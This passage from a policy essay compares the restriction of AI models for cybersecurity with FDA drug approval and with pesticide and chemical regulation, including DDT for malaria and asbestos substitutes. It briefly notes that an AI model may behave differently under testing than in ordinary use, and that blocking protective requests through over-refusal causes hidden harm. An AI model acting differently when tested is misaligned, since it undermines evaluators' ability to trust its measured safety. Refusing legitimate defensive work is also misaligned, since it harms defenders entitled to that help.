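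Releasing a model can also favor attackers. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster, and release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders within a year. Commey also separates skilled attackers from opportunists, who have few other routes to a strong model. A restriction may deny opportunists nearly all of that capability while barely slowing a skilled attacker such as an intelligence service. Commey concludes that when a hostile state already has an equivalent model, withholding one is justified only if the misuse and extreme losses this prevents elsewhere outweigh what defenders lose.

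*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) reports an experiment in which a system that did not use the restricted frontier model found all nine of its targets with expert help, after months of design work, but none on its own. Experts could evidently get around the restriction, while a typical attacker probably could not. The paper also cites a UK AI Security Institute test of another developer's model, conducted about three weeks after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The other developer's model scored 71.4% on expert-level cyber tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. A restriction on one company's model is less useful once a rival's model can do the same work, though how much less depends on who can use the rival's model.

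### When repair is the bottleneck

The loss to defenders, x, can be zero even if they lose a powerful tool. If a company repairs ten flaws a week and already has a list of 500, a tool that finds more flaws won't help it for almost a year, unless the tool finds one serious enough to repair first.

Attackers also search for flaws, and a company that doesn't know about a flaw can't repair it or disconnect the affected system. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) simulates 260 connected systems and finds that backlogs and break-ins increase once AI finds flaws faster than staff can repair them. Too many reports also make it harder to pick out the urgent ones. But the model assigns no risk to flaws that the company hasn't found, so discovery can only make things worse. The simulation is therefore better evidence that repair capacity matters than that limiting discovery would make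 a company safer.

The bottleneck argument is weaker where there is no standing backlog. Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, model a flaw's lifetime as the time to find it, plus the wait for repair, plus the repair itself. Slowing discovery therefore still hurts defenders when waiting and repair take most of that time, though it hurts them less. Suppose discovery takes two weeks on average, and waiting and repair take ten. A restriction that doubles discovery time then lengthens the average lifetime from 12 weeks to 14. If discovery takes ten weeks, and waiting and repair take two, the same restriction lengthens it from 12 weeks to 22.

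Cosandal and colleagues' model also has a threshold. Attackers who exploit a flaw attract others, so the number of attackers can grow until someone repairs the flaw. The expected number of successful attacks stays finite only if discovery and repair, after allowing for the flow of new flaws, are each faster than that growth, so faster repair can't make up for discovery that is too slow. In one example, attackers and defenders speed up by the same factor. Repair keeps up, but attackers outpace discovery and the system fails.

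The value of finding flaws also depends on how much attacks cost. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) compares a defender who can invest only in finding flaws with one who can also invest in responding faster to break-ins. When attacks are very cheap, the second defender puts all the extra money into response, and total costs fall from 6.57 to 4.10 in the model's units. When attacks cost twice as much, investing in both is better. If AI makes attacks cheap, a restriction that covers response tools could therefore do more harm than one that covers only tools for finding flaws.

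### Delay and head starts

The first version of the model leaves out timing, but many AI restrictions are temporary. Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws, an AI model lets the company repair ten a week, and attackers will have a similar model in week 26.

| Policy | Defenders start | Attackers gain the capability | Flaws repaired by then | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate access for defenders | Week 0 | Week 26 | 260 | 740 |
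| 12-week delay for defenders alone | Week 12 | Week 26 | 140 | 860 |
| 12-week delay for both | Week 12 | Week 38 | 260 | 740 |
| 12-week delay for attackers alone | Week 0 | Week 38 | 380 | 620 |

The number of repairs depends only on the gap between the two dates. Delaying only defenders leaves 16% more flaws open. If harm is proportional to open flaws, the delay would have to prevent about 14% of attacks in some other way to offset the added harm. Delaying both sides does not reduce the number of repairs and postpones the attacks by 12 weeks. Differential access, shown in the last row, is meant to let defenders start while attackers wait.

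*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this choice as a game. An AI developer can release a model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to the defender first. As with the OpenBSD flaw, the defender must complete more steps than the attacker, and users take about nine weeks to install a finished repair. The developer weighs the defender's losses against its own losses from delaying the release.

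Giving both sides a better model barely helps the defender. As the shared model improves from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks rise from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, and the defender's score improves only from −13.79 to −13.22. When the defender has Mythos Preview and the attacker has only its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, the defender's score improves to −9.47 and attacks fall to 0.26 per round. Across four generations of models, giving the defender a head start was the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations. For Mythos Preview, the best head start was 24 weeks.

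This result seems to conflict with Garfinkel and Dafoe's, in which enough shared capability eventually favors defense. The results differ because Garfinkel and Dafoe count a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, while Landolt and colleagues count it as harmful until users install the repair. AI doesn't shorten that wait in their model, so equal progress helps the attacker more.

The 24-week figure is much less certain than the general finding. It depends on an assumed cost of delay, which Landolt and colleagues had no public data to estimate. They also estimated each side's abilities by asking GPT-5.1 to play five security experts, and the best head start fell to 12 weeks when the software had one flaw instead of two. More importantly, the model has a single defender, who always gets early access, and an attacker who can't find a substitute before the head start ends. It therefore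 doesn't represent a school district outside the early-access program.

In Commey's model, a head start succeeds only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need two years on average and attackers only three months, a one-year head start succeeds just 11% of the time, and an unlimited one would hardly do better. If defenders need about five months and attackers about a year, as in Commey's baseline, a six-month head start has a 60% chance of success. It is therefore hard to judge a head start by its length without also knowing how fast defenders work.

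Commey also compares four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, a head start followed by publication in 31%, permanently controlled access in 18%, and publication with minimal safeguards in 7%. These figures are not probabilities. When Commey allows a wider range of assumptions, the share for controlled access rises to 32%, almost level with safeguarded publication. Policymakers can't use the model to choose a policy until someone measures its inputs, including how long attackers need to find a substitute and how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

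### What an average leaves out

An estimate of expected loss can miss a rare catastrophe. The restriction in the earlier example raised the loss from 10 to 10.4. If there is also a one-in-1,000 chance of a disaster that would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss without the restriction is 11. If the restriction halves the chance of disaster, the expected loss with it is 10.9, so it is worthwhile even though it makes everyday attacks worse. But a restriction could also increase the expected loss from disasters if the restricted tool would have contained them. An analyst should therefore estimate a and x separately for ordinary and extreme attacks.

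Averages also hide weak targets. Imagine nine organizations that stop 95% of attacks and one that stops 45%, for an average of 90%. A restriction cuts attacks by 20% and leaves the nine organizations' defenses unchanged, but the weak organization now stops only 30%. If attackers choose targets at random, successful attacks fall from 10 to 9.2 for every 100 attempted before the restriction. If they all attack the weak organization, successful attacks rise from 55 to 56. Murphy and Stone expect AI to make such targeting more common, because cheaper attacks make it profitable to target organizations that previously weren't worth attacking. The example assumes that the weak organization was using the restricted tool, but many such organizations use no AI in their defenses.

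The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows a or x precisely. With D at 0.9, suppose the restriction could prevent 5% to 40% of attacks and lower D by 0 to 5 percentage points. The loss could then range from 6 to 14.25, compared with 10 without the restriction. Expert judgment may not narrow that range much. In *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), Garfinkel and Dafoe recall that most analysts before the First World War failed to see how far machine guns and barbed wire had shifted the balance toward defense.

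### Precaution when both choices are dangerous

One response to such uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which in its strong form calls for regulating an activity that might cause serious harm even without proof that it will. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that this version "leads in no direction at all" because regulation also creates risks, so the principle forbids the regulation it demands. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Sunstein adds that the principle seems helpful only to people who look at some of the risks and ignore the rest. A regulator would make that mistake by withholding a biology model to prevent an engineered epidemic without asking whether vaccine developers need it.

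Sunstein defends a narrower rule, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle, for potential disasters whose probability nobody can estimate. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the principle would justify regulating AI to prevent an existential disaster even without conclusive evidence of the danger. This is a serious argument for restriction when only one choice could end in catastrophe. But if releasing the biology model could lead to an epidemic and withholding it could leave the world without a vaccine for one, both choices have a similar worst case, and the principle can't decide between them.

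When the evidence is poor, precaution can still favor withholding a model, because a developer can release it later but can't recall published weights. This argument is weaker if an epidemic could begin during the delay, because deaths are irreversible too. A temporary restriction is also reversible only if someone is prepared to lift it. Commey proposes that developers write down in advance what would make them reconsider a decision, such as a new foreign model with published weights, a sharp drop in the cost of running such a model, or defenders' failure to install the protections that the delay was meant to allow.

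## Delay as a harm in drug approval

Drug regulators have long dealt with restrictions that also delay protection. In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The target risk is that patients take dangerous or useless drugs. The countervailing risk is that people suffer or die while a drug that would have helped them is still being tested or reviewed.

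The FDA can approve a drug that does not work or does more harm than good (a Type I error), or it can reject a drug that works (a Type II error). With the same evidence, a stricter standard leads to fewer bad approvals but more rejections of good drugs. A larger trial reduces both kinds of error, but it takes longer, and patients outside the trial have to wait for the result.

### Why delay is harder to see

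Around 1960 Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the FDA, kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects abroad, off the US market because she considered the tests inadequate. *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (Seidman, 1977) reports that about 20,000 Americans still received it as an experimental drug, and that ten of the women among them had babies with deformities. In 1962 Congress responded with amendments that required companies to prove that a drug works, not just that it is safe, and to get the FDA's permission before testing it on people. The work required for an application grew both before and after the amendments. The drug company Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a new product in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anesthetic in 1968.

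A bad drug has identifiable victims, whose families can testify and blame a particular decision. When a good drug arrives two years late, patients die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) calls these deaths an "invisible graveyard". In 1974, the FDA's commissioner told senators that the agency could not find one congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals had been so frequent that the agency had not tried to count them. Officials who want to avoid such hearings therefore have a reason to ask for one more study.

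Companies also create pressure in the other direction by lobbying constantly for approval. In 1974 eleven FDA scientists complained that their managers supported them when they recommended a drug and harassed them when they questioned one. Government investigators later found that managers had sidelined reviewers who were hostile to the industry, though mainly because the managers themselves believed in faster approval. Because the harm from delay is invisible, there is good reason to suspect that regulators are too cautious, but this doesn't prove that a particular agency is.

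### Peltzman's study of the 1962 amendments

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known attempt to compare the two kinds of error. He used earlier trends in the drug market to estimate that 41 drugs with new active ingredients would have appeared each year without the amendments, compared with 16 under the new law, according to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021).

This decline could have been a success if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman used sales data to check. If exaggerated claims had misled doctors before 1962, doctors should have prescribed less of a new drug after some experience with it. But demand four years after a drug's launch was about the same as at the start. Peltzman concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs, so the law could save only about $100 million a year. He estimated that it caused losses of $300 million to $400 million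 from fewer new drugs and less information about them, and about $50 million from weaker competition. The net loss was comparable to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

The FDA objected that the decline had begun before 1962, but Peltzman's model already allowed for this. It also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed roughly constant for 22 years, so the law had mainly kept out minor ones. Peltzman answered that the agency's choice of which drugs were important was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

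A more serious objection was that sales may not show whether a drug works. Senator Gaylord Nelson pointed to a drug that doctors prescribed often, although most experts thought they should hardly use it at all. Many patients recover without treatment, so doctors can't easily learn from experience whether a drug works, and it may sell steadily only because they are still mistaken about it.

Peltzman's conclusions about safety were weaker still, because nobody knew how many disasters the amendments had prevented. An economist working for a government review panel concluded that the available evidence was insufficient to determine the amendments' overall effect on consumers. Peltzman's study is good evidence that the amendments reduced the number of new drugs, but much weaker evidence that patients were worse off as a result.

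### The drug lag

To identify the drugs that Americans were missing, the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the medicines that became available in the United States and Britain from 1962 to 1971. He assumed that the two countries' rules had been much more alike before the amendments. More drugs were available only in Britain than only in the United States. Wardell reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and surveyed doctors in both countries. British doctors considered the drugs important, while American doctors had mostly not heard of them. He concluded that Britain had benefited from earlier access and suffered few additional side effects.

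The FDA at first replied that Americans were not missing any important drug "known to be safe and effective". Seidman points out that this was nearly circular, since the FDA recognized a drug as safe and effective only when the evidence met its own standard. In 1974 the head of its drug bureau withdrew the claim and admitted that some foreign drugs offered potential gains. Some of the delay came from within the agency rather than from the law. The FDA approved no new heart drugs from 1968 to 1972, and staff members told Seidman that one suspicious reviewer had been able to block them.

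One of the critics' examples was practolol, a heart drug available in Britain that suited some patients with asthma who could not take the American alternative. After several years of use, British doctors discovered that it could badly damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in the mid-1970s. The example then counted against the critics, because it showed that a comparison made soon after a drug is introduced can miss harms that take years to appear.

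### Faster review and drug safety

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 provided a more direct test of faster review. Companies began paying fees that the FDA used to hire reviewers, and the agency promised to meet deadlines. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. To estimate the harm, they looked at drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons. These drugs caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years of life. Philipson and colleagues called this an extreme upper bound because it attributed every withdrawal to the new system and assumed that the withdrawn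 drugs had helped nobody.

But the bound was probably far too low, because it relied on side effects that patients, doctors and companies had chosen to report to the FDA, and most side effects go unreported. In 2005 the FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues used a health insurer's records to study Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker had withdrawn the year before. They estimated that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, and each person who died lost about 16 years of life, the total loss from Vioxx was at least 600,000 years. That is about twice the highest estimate of the years of life gained from faster review.

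This shows how one mistake with a widely used drug can outweigh years of benefits, just as a rare catastrophe can change the result in the model of AI restrictions. It doesn't show that the fees did more harm than good, since a slower review might have approved Vioxx too. The clearest evidence of the drug's danger came from trials that finished after approval.

Deadlines may create a separate problem if reviewers rush to meet them. In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. According to Psychiatric Times, they recommended hiring more reviewers instead of relying on deadlines. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, reexamined a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter's team and found clear errors in its data. After they corrected these and accounted for other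 differences between drugs, the link between deadlines and safety problems was no longer statistically significant. Safety withdrawals are rare, however, so the data could easily miss a real effect. NBER's *The Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* says the evidence about the FDA's own policies falls short of what a drug needs for approval.

### A different threshold for each disease

Drug trials usually set the chance of approving a useless drug at 2.5%, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculates, for each of 25 deadly diseases, the threshold that would minimize expected harm to patients.

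The calculation compares the harm of the disease with the harm of side effects. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), which presents an earlier version, rates the severity of each from 0 to 1. It adds a disease's deaths to the years patients live with disability, weighted by how disabling the condition is, and divides the total by the number of people who have the disease or die of it. Pancreatic cancer scores 0.71, while the side effects of medical treatment score 0.07. Rejecting an effective drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one with side effects.

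A trial produces a test score. A useless drug scores 0 on average, and an effective one scores d, which increases with the size of the trial. If a new drug is equally likely to be useless or effective, the best passing score is

passing score = d/2 − ln(R)/d

where R is the harm of rejecting an effective drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the two harms are equal, R is 1 and the passing score is halfway between 0 and d. For pancreatic cancer, R is about 10 and d about 2.8, so the passing score is about 0.6. The usual passing score is 1.96.

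The best size for a trial also depends on the disease. Each additional patient makes the result more reliable but delays an effective drug for everyone else, so trials for the deadliest diseases should be smaller. The 2015 version gives these results:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
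| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The 2019 version gives similar ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. By this measure, the usual 2.5% is much too strict for some diseases and too lenient for others.

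The exact figures are less reliable than the general pattern. If 60% of new pancreatic cancer drugs work instead of 50%, the best threshold rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. The calculation also treats the quality of new drugs as fixed, although a lenient standard would probably attract worse ones. Law professor Amy Kapczynski, quoted in AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until a regulator gave companies a reason to find out. If more than a quarter of useless drugs could pass, companies would have less reason to run careful trials.

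The FDA has been slow to move away from a fixed error rate. Its guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence, still lists matching a chosen Type I error rate as the first method for setting a standard of success. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) describes this as disappointing.

### Exceptions for urgent cases

The FDA has mostly dealt with delay by creating exceptions to its normal process. Patients forced some of these changes. In 1988, members of the AIDS group ACT UP protested at the agency's headquarters with cardboard tombstones, one of which read "Dead from FDA red tape", according to *The Death Toll of Delay* (2021).

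Expanded access lets seriously ill patients take an experimental drug outside a trial if they have no good alternative. This helps people who can't wait for approval, while the drug stays off the general market. The FDA grants nearly all requests, but it can't make a company supply the drug, and patients need a doctor who will handle the paperwork. Expanded access can also mean losing the chance to learn whether a treatment works. In 2020 tens of thousands of Americans with COVID-19 received blood plasma from recovered patients through such a program, which had no comparison group and so could not show whether the plasma helped. A large randomized British trial later found that the plasma did not reduce deaths among hospitalized patients.

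Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has allowed companies to sell a drug for a serious disease based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumor. The company must then confirm that patients live longer or feel better. Early approval shortens the wait, but patients may take a useless drug until the later trial is finished. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011 and failed its confirmatory trial in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023.

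The early sign of benefit may also fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. In 2021 the FDA gave accelerated approval to the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm because it removed a protein from the brain. Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* describes how the agency's reviewers worked to rebut its outside advisers, who had voted almost unanimously against the drug. The manufacturer abandoned Aduhelm in 2024 without completing the confirmatory trial. Since late 2022 the FDA has been able to require that such a trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

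Congress created emergency use authorization in 2004, after the anthrax attacks of 2001. It lets the FDA permit an unapproved product during a declared emergency if the product may be effective, its likely benefits exceed its risks, and no adequate approved alternative is available. This lower standard is useful in an epidemic, when delay does harm. Mulligan (2021), in *Economic Activity and the Value of Medical Innovation during a Pandemic*, argues that a partly effective vaccine during a pandemic is better than a more effective one afterward. Mulligan estimates that delaying COVID-19 vaccines by half a year cost the United States about a trillion dollars, according to the Becker Friedman Institute.

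Mulligan points out that people also turn to untested remedies while they wait, so a strict standard does not necessarily keep them away from unproven treatments. But a lenient standard can give such treatments official support. The FDA authorized the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some COVID-19 patients in March 2020 and revoked the authorization in June, after evidence showed it was unlikely to work.

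Restricted distribution makes a dangerous drug available under strict conditions. Thalidomide reached the US market this way in 1998, as a leprosy treatment. Doctors, pharmacies and patients had to register, and women who could become pregnant had to take pregnancy tests and use contraception. The system keeps the drug away from the people it would harm most without denying it to everyone else. But the restrictions can also cut patients off. When the program for the acne drug isotretinoin moved to a new website in December 2021, many patients and pharmacists could not log in, and some patients missed treatment. Some manufacturers also cited safety restrictions to refuse samples to competitors who wanted to make cheaper versions, until Congress gave those competitors a right to sue in 2019.

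### Coronavirus testing in early 2020

The Seattle Flu Study collected nasal swabs from people with coughs and fevers and tested them for influenza and other viruses. In January 2020, doctors found the first known American case of COVID-19 in the Seattle area. Helen Chu, an infectious disease specialist, and her colleagues on the study soon developed a coronavirus test. They could have used it on their local swabs to look for infections that nobody suspected.

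But the study's research laboratory lacked the federal certification needed to report results for patient care. The participants had also consented to flu research, but not to having their coronavirus results shared with health officials. Federal officials would not let the team go ahead.

The FDA normally let hospital laboratories with the right certification use their own tests without its review. Once the government declared an emergency, the FDA expected them to obtain emergency use authorization first, so a procedure meant to speed up access slowed them down. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had an authorized test, but a faulty component prevented most state laboratories from using it for much of February. The CDC also recommended testing mainly for people who had recently been to China or near a known case.

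On February 25 Chu's team began testing its swabs without permission. It soon found the virus in a teenager who had not traveled recently, and the state's laboratory confirmed the result. Genetic analysis suggested the virus had been spreading in the area for weeks. Officials nevertheless told the team to stop testing. On February 29 the FDA began allowing certified laboratories to use their own tests before it had reviewed them.

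The CDC's kits were faulty because of a manufacturing failure, but regulation prevented other laboratories from making up for it. Nobody knows how many infections earlier testing in Seattle would have prevented, since that depends on what officials would have done with the results. Certification and consent also protect patients. They matter most when a laboratory's result decides someone's treatment, and less when a research team is looking for signs of an outbreak and a public laboratory can check each positive result.

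The FDA soon made the opposite mistake. In March it let companies sell antibody tests, which look for signs of past infection, without its review. Many were inaccurate, and in May the agency tightened the rules again.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Opponents of an approval system for AI often cite this history. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, for example, argues that such a system would delay protective uses like finding software flaws. The Cato Institute argues that the US government's vetting of new models already amounts to an "FDA for AI." But AI models differ from drugs in ways that affect both errors.

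The argument that people should be free to accept a risk for themselves is much weaker for AI than for drugs. A drug mostly endangers the patient who takes it, so it can be reasonable to let a dying person try an unproven treatment. Some drug use also endangers others, since overuse of antibiotics breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. But a hospital that wants an AI model can't accept the risk of misuse on behalf of the people an attacker might harm with it.

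The risks of AI are also harder to measure than those of drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) points out that drug reviewers know most of what can go wrong, such as liver damage, and can often estimate how likely it is from trials. An AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and its worst outcomes may be ones nobody has imagined. Users can also modify a model after approval, and thieves can steal it before approval, whereas a failed drug in storage is unlikely to hurt anyone.

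No trial could therefore produce a threshold for AI-assisted epidemics like the one for pancreatic cancer drugs. The method could still help with smaller decisions. A developer can measure how many attacks and protective requests a safety classifier blocks at each setting, then choose a setting based on how much harm missed attacks and blocked protective requests cause. As with drugs, the best setting would depend on the use.

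Perhaps the most important difference is that an approved drug does not help an adversary. Waiting for a drug produces better evidence but doesn't weaken the disease, while giving defenders a head start, as in Project Glasswing, can leave attackers with fewer flaws to exploit. The drug lag is a better analogy when attackers already have an equivalent model and only defenders are waiting.

The bias against invisible victims probably exists in AI too, but in a weaker form. Unlike the FDA, AI companies lose sales when they withhold a product, which gives them a reason to release it. But an employee deciding whether to block a request may still expect more blame for allowing a misuse that makes the news than for blocking work that could have found a software flaw. A company or regulator could correct this by investigating harmful refusals as seriously as harmful releases.

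Conditional releases of AI models could have the same problem with follow-up that the FDA has had. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years after approval, companies had fulfilled only 31% of their commitments to do further studies. A promise to study a model after release needs a deadline and a penalty for missing it. The plasma program shows a related risk of early access to AI models. Unless a developer records what defenders do with a model and compares them with similar organizations that lack it, a large program can end without anyone learning whether access helped.

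Seattle's experience suggests settling permissions before an emergency. An AI developer could verify public health laboratories in advance and agree on which restricted questions its model will answer for them during an outbreak. The laboratories could then start work at once instead of applying for access while the disease spreads.

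## Protective uses and substitutes in pesticide and chemical law

While drug regulators mostly decide whether a product may be sold, regulators of pesticides and industrial chemicals more often decide which uses of a substance may continue, because the same substance can protect people in one place and poison them in another. An insecticide that stops malaria when workers spray it on bedroom walls may kill fish when farmers spray it on cotton. Two ideas from these laws bear on AI: a regulator can weigh a protective use separately from a substance's other uses, and before banning a use, it can ask what people will turn to instead.

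### Weighing public health pesticides separately

In the United States, a company must register a pesticide with EPA before selling it. According to EPA, the company must show that the product, used as directed, "will not generally cause unreasonable adverse effects on the environment." The environment includes people, and the word "unreasonable" allows for some harm. The U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* requires EPA to judge a risk by "taking into account the economic, social, and environmental costs and benefits" of using the pesticide. The National Academies' *FIFRA and the RPAR Process* justifies such a test on the grounds that removing an important pesticide with no substitute can create unacceptable risks and costs of its own.

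Weighing all of a pesticide's harms and benefits together can still lead to the wrong decision when the pesticide has one large use and one small protective use. Suppose a product seriously poisons ten people a year, nine on farms and one during mosquito control, while the mosquito control prevents four equally serious cases of disease. The product as a whole harms more people than it protects, but mosquito control alone prevents four cases of disease and causes one poisoning, so EPA could end the farm uses and keep the protective one.

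In 1996, Congress required EPA to consider the risks and benefits of public health pesticides separately from those of other pesticides. EPA must also weigh the risks of a public health pesticide against the diseases that the target pest spreads. The rule doesn't guarantee approval, since a mosquito spray adds little benefit if a safer one works equally well. The rule also depends on being able to distinguish public health uses from other uses. An inspector can tell whether a pesticide is being sprayed on a bedroom wall or a cotton field, but an AI developer may receive the same request from an attacker and from a defender looking for a software flaw.

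The 1996 law was stricter about pesticide residues in food. EPA generally can't offset a danger to consumers with a benefit to farmers. A narrow exception covers some residues when the pesticide protects consumers from a greater danger to their health than the residue poses.

An earlier dispute shows why such an exception might matter. In 1984 EPA suspended the use of ethylene dibromide, a fumigant that causes cancer in animals, on stored grain. Critics pointed out that insects damage grain and help molds grow, and that some molds produce aflatoxin, a powerful carcinogen. The biochemist Bruce Ames later calculated that the aflatoxin in an average peanut butter sandwich was a much greater cancer hazard than a day's intake of fumigant residues. He was comparing the danger of the two poisons, but the countervailing risk was only the additional aflatoxin that people ate because of the suspension.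 Estimating it would require measurements of grain from before and after.

### Emergencies that return every year

The pesticide law also lets EPA exempt a state or federal agency from the registration rules in an emergency. EPA's regulations define an emergency as an urgent, non-routine situation in which no registered pesticide or other practical method is adequate. Most exemptions last up to a year. In a crisis, a state can start spraying before EPA has reviewed a full application, which is useful if a mosquito-borne disease suddenly appears.

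A significant economic loss can also count as an emergency. Many exemptions protect crops rather than people, and some have become routine. Congress's investigators warned in 1991 that repeated exemptions were open to abuse, because a manufacturer that can sell a product under them has less reason to finish the studies required for registration.

Sulfoxaflor, an insecticide that is toxic to bees, is a more recent example. In 2015 a federal appeals court canceled its registration because EPA had too little evidence about its effect on bees. EPA then allowed it on cotton and sorghum under emergency exemptions. The Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, counted eleven states with such exemptions in 2019, ten of which had received them for at least four years in a row. EPA registered sulfoxaflor for both crops that year.

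Farmers did have a real problem, since an aphid that attacks sorghum had recently spread across the South. But a pest that returns every summer is no longer non-routine, and an annual exemption is a poor substitute for a full review. EPA's inspector general found in 2018 that the agency had no measures of how well the exemption process protected health and the environment.

### DDT and malaria

DDT is the best-known case of a restricted substance with a protective use. It is a cheap, long-lasting insecticide that builds up in animals' fat and thins the eggshells of some birds. The United States ended most uses in 1972 but made an exception for public health. South Africa stopped using DDT on farms in the 1970s but kept using it against malaria. Workers sprayed the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after feeding. This takes far less DDT than spraying fields.

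The South African provinces of KwaZulu-Natal and Mpumalanga stopped spraying DDT in 1996, although no treaty required them to. *Malaria control in South Africa 2000–2010* attributes the decision to negative perceptions of the chemical in the communities being sprayed. The provinces switched to pyrethroids, a newer class of insecticides, and tests at the time showed that the one they chose worked as well as DDT.

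It stopped working in KwaZulu-Natal. *Anopheles funestus*, a mosquito that DDT had eliminated from South Africa in the 1950s, reappeared there in 1999–2000. According to *Pyrethroid resistance in southern African Anopheles funestus extends to Likoma Island*, the returning mosquitoes resisted both pyrethroids and carbamates, another class of insecticide. About one in twenty carried the malaria parasite. *High levels of imported asymptomatic malaria but limited local transmission in KwaZulu-Natal* recounts that the province reported more than 40,000 malaria cases and over 300 deaths in 2000. The epidemic brought a seven-fold increase in cases over 1994, according to *Indoor collections of the Anopheles funestus group*. In March 2000 the province resumed using DDT in traditional houses and continued to use pyrethroids.

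Cases then fell steeply, but changes in DDT use don't fully explain either the epidemic or its decline. *Effect of Artemether-Lumefantrine Policy and Improved Vector Control on Malaria Burden* identifies the resistant mosquitoes and malaria parasites resistant to the standard drug as the two main causes of the epidemic. The province introduced a better drug in 2001, and spraying also began across the border in southern Mozambique. Mpumalanga also had an epidemic in 2000, with 13,856 cases, which *Changes in malaria morbidity and mortality in Mpumalanga Province, South Africa* attributes to floods.

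Mozambique's experience supports the view that resistance mattered. The country replaced DDT with a pyrethroid in 1993, but mosquitoes quickly became resistant. It stopped using the pyrethroid in 2000 and returned to DDT in 2005. Casimiro, Hemingway and colleagues (2007), in *Monitoring the operational impact of insecticide usage for malaria control*, say that choice was based on which insecticides still killed the local mosquitoes and on the cost of spraying.

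In both countries the substitute was reasonable when officials adopted it but became inadequate later. A regulator that checks a substitute only when it imposes a ban would have missed this. Keeping several insecticides available helps, but DDT is not a permanent solution, because mosquitoes in many places resist it too. Heavy spraying on farms encouraged some of that resistance, so limits on farm use can have the ancillary benefit of keeping DDT effective against malaria.

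The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants adopted in 2001, bans DDT in farming but lets countries produce and use it against disease-carrying insects. This exception applies where no safe, effective and affordable alternative is available locally. Countries must register to use DDT and must follow the World Health Organization's guidelines.

The use of DDT against malaria was never banned worldwide, contrary to the popular claim that a worldwide DDT ban killed millions of people. Sri Lanka, a common example, stopped spraying because malaria had almost disappeared, then had a huge epidemic in the late 1960s, several years before the US restricted DDT. The study of KwaZulu-Natal's new drug policy attributes the later rise of malaria in Africa mainly to parasites' resistance to two cheap drugs.

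A narrower version of the claim is more credible. Early plans for the Stockholm Convention aimed to eliminate DDT, and malaria scientists had to campaign for the exception. For years, some aid donors were also reluctant to pay for DDT, so a poor country with a legal right to spray may have been unable to do so. Nobody can say how many deaths this caused, but an exemption protects people only if someone will supply the exempted product.

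### Asbestos and the brakes that would replace it

The main American precedent on substitutes is *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), in which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reviewed a ban on asbestos. Asbestos is a heat-resistant, fibrous mineral whose dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. In 1989, after ten years of work and a review of more than a hundred studies, EPA banned almost all asbestos products in three stages under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the main US law on industrial chemicals. The agency expected to save 202 lives, or 148 if it gave less weight to lives saved later, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

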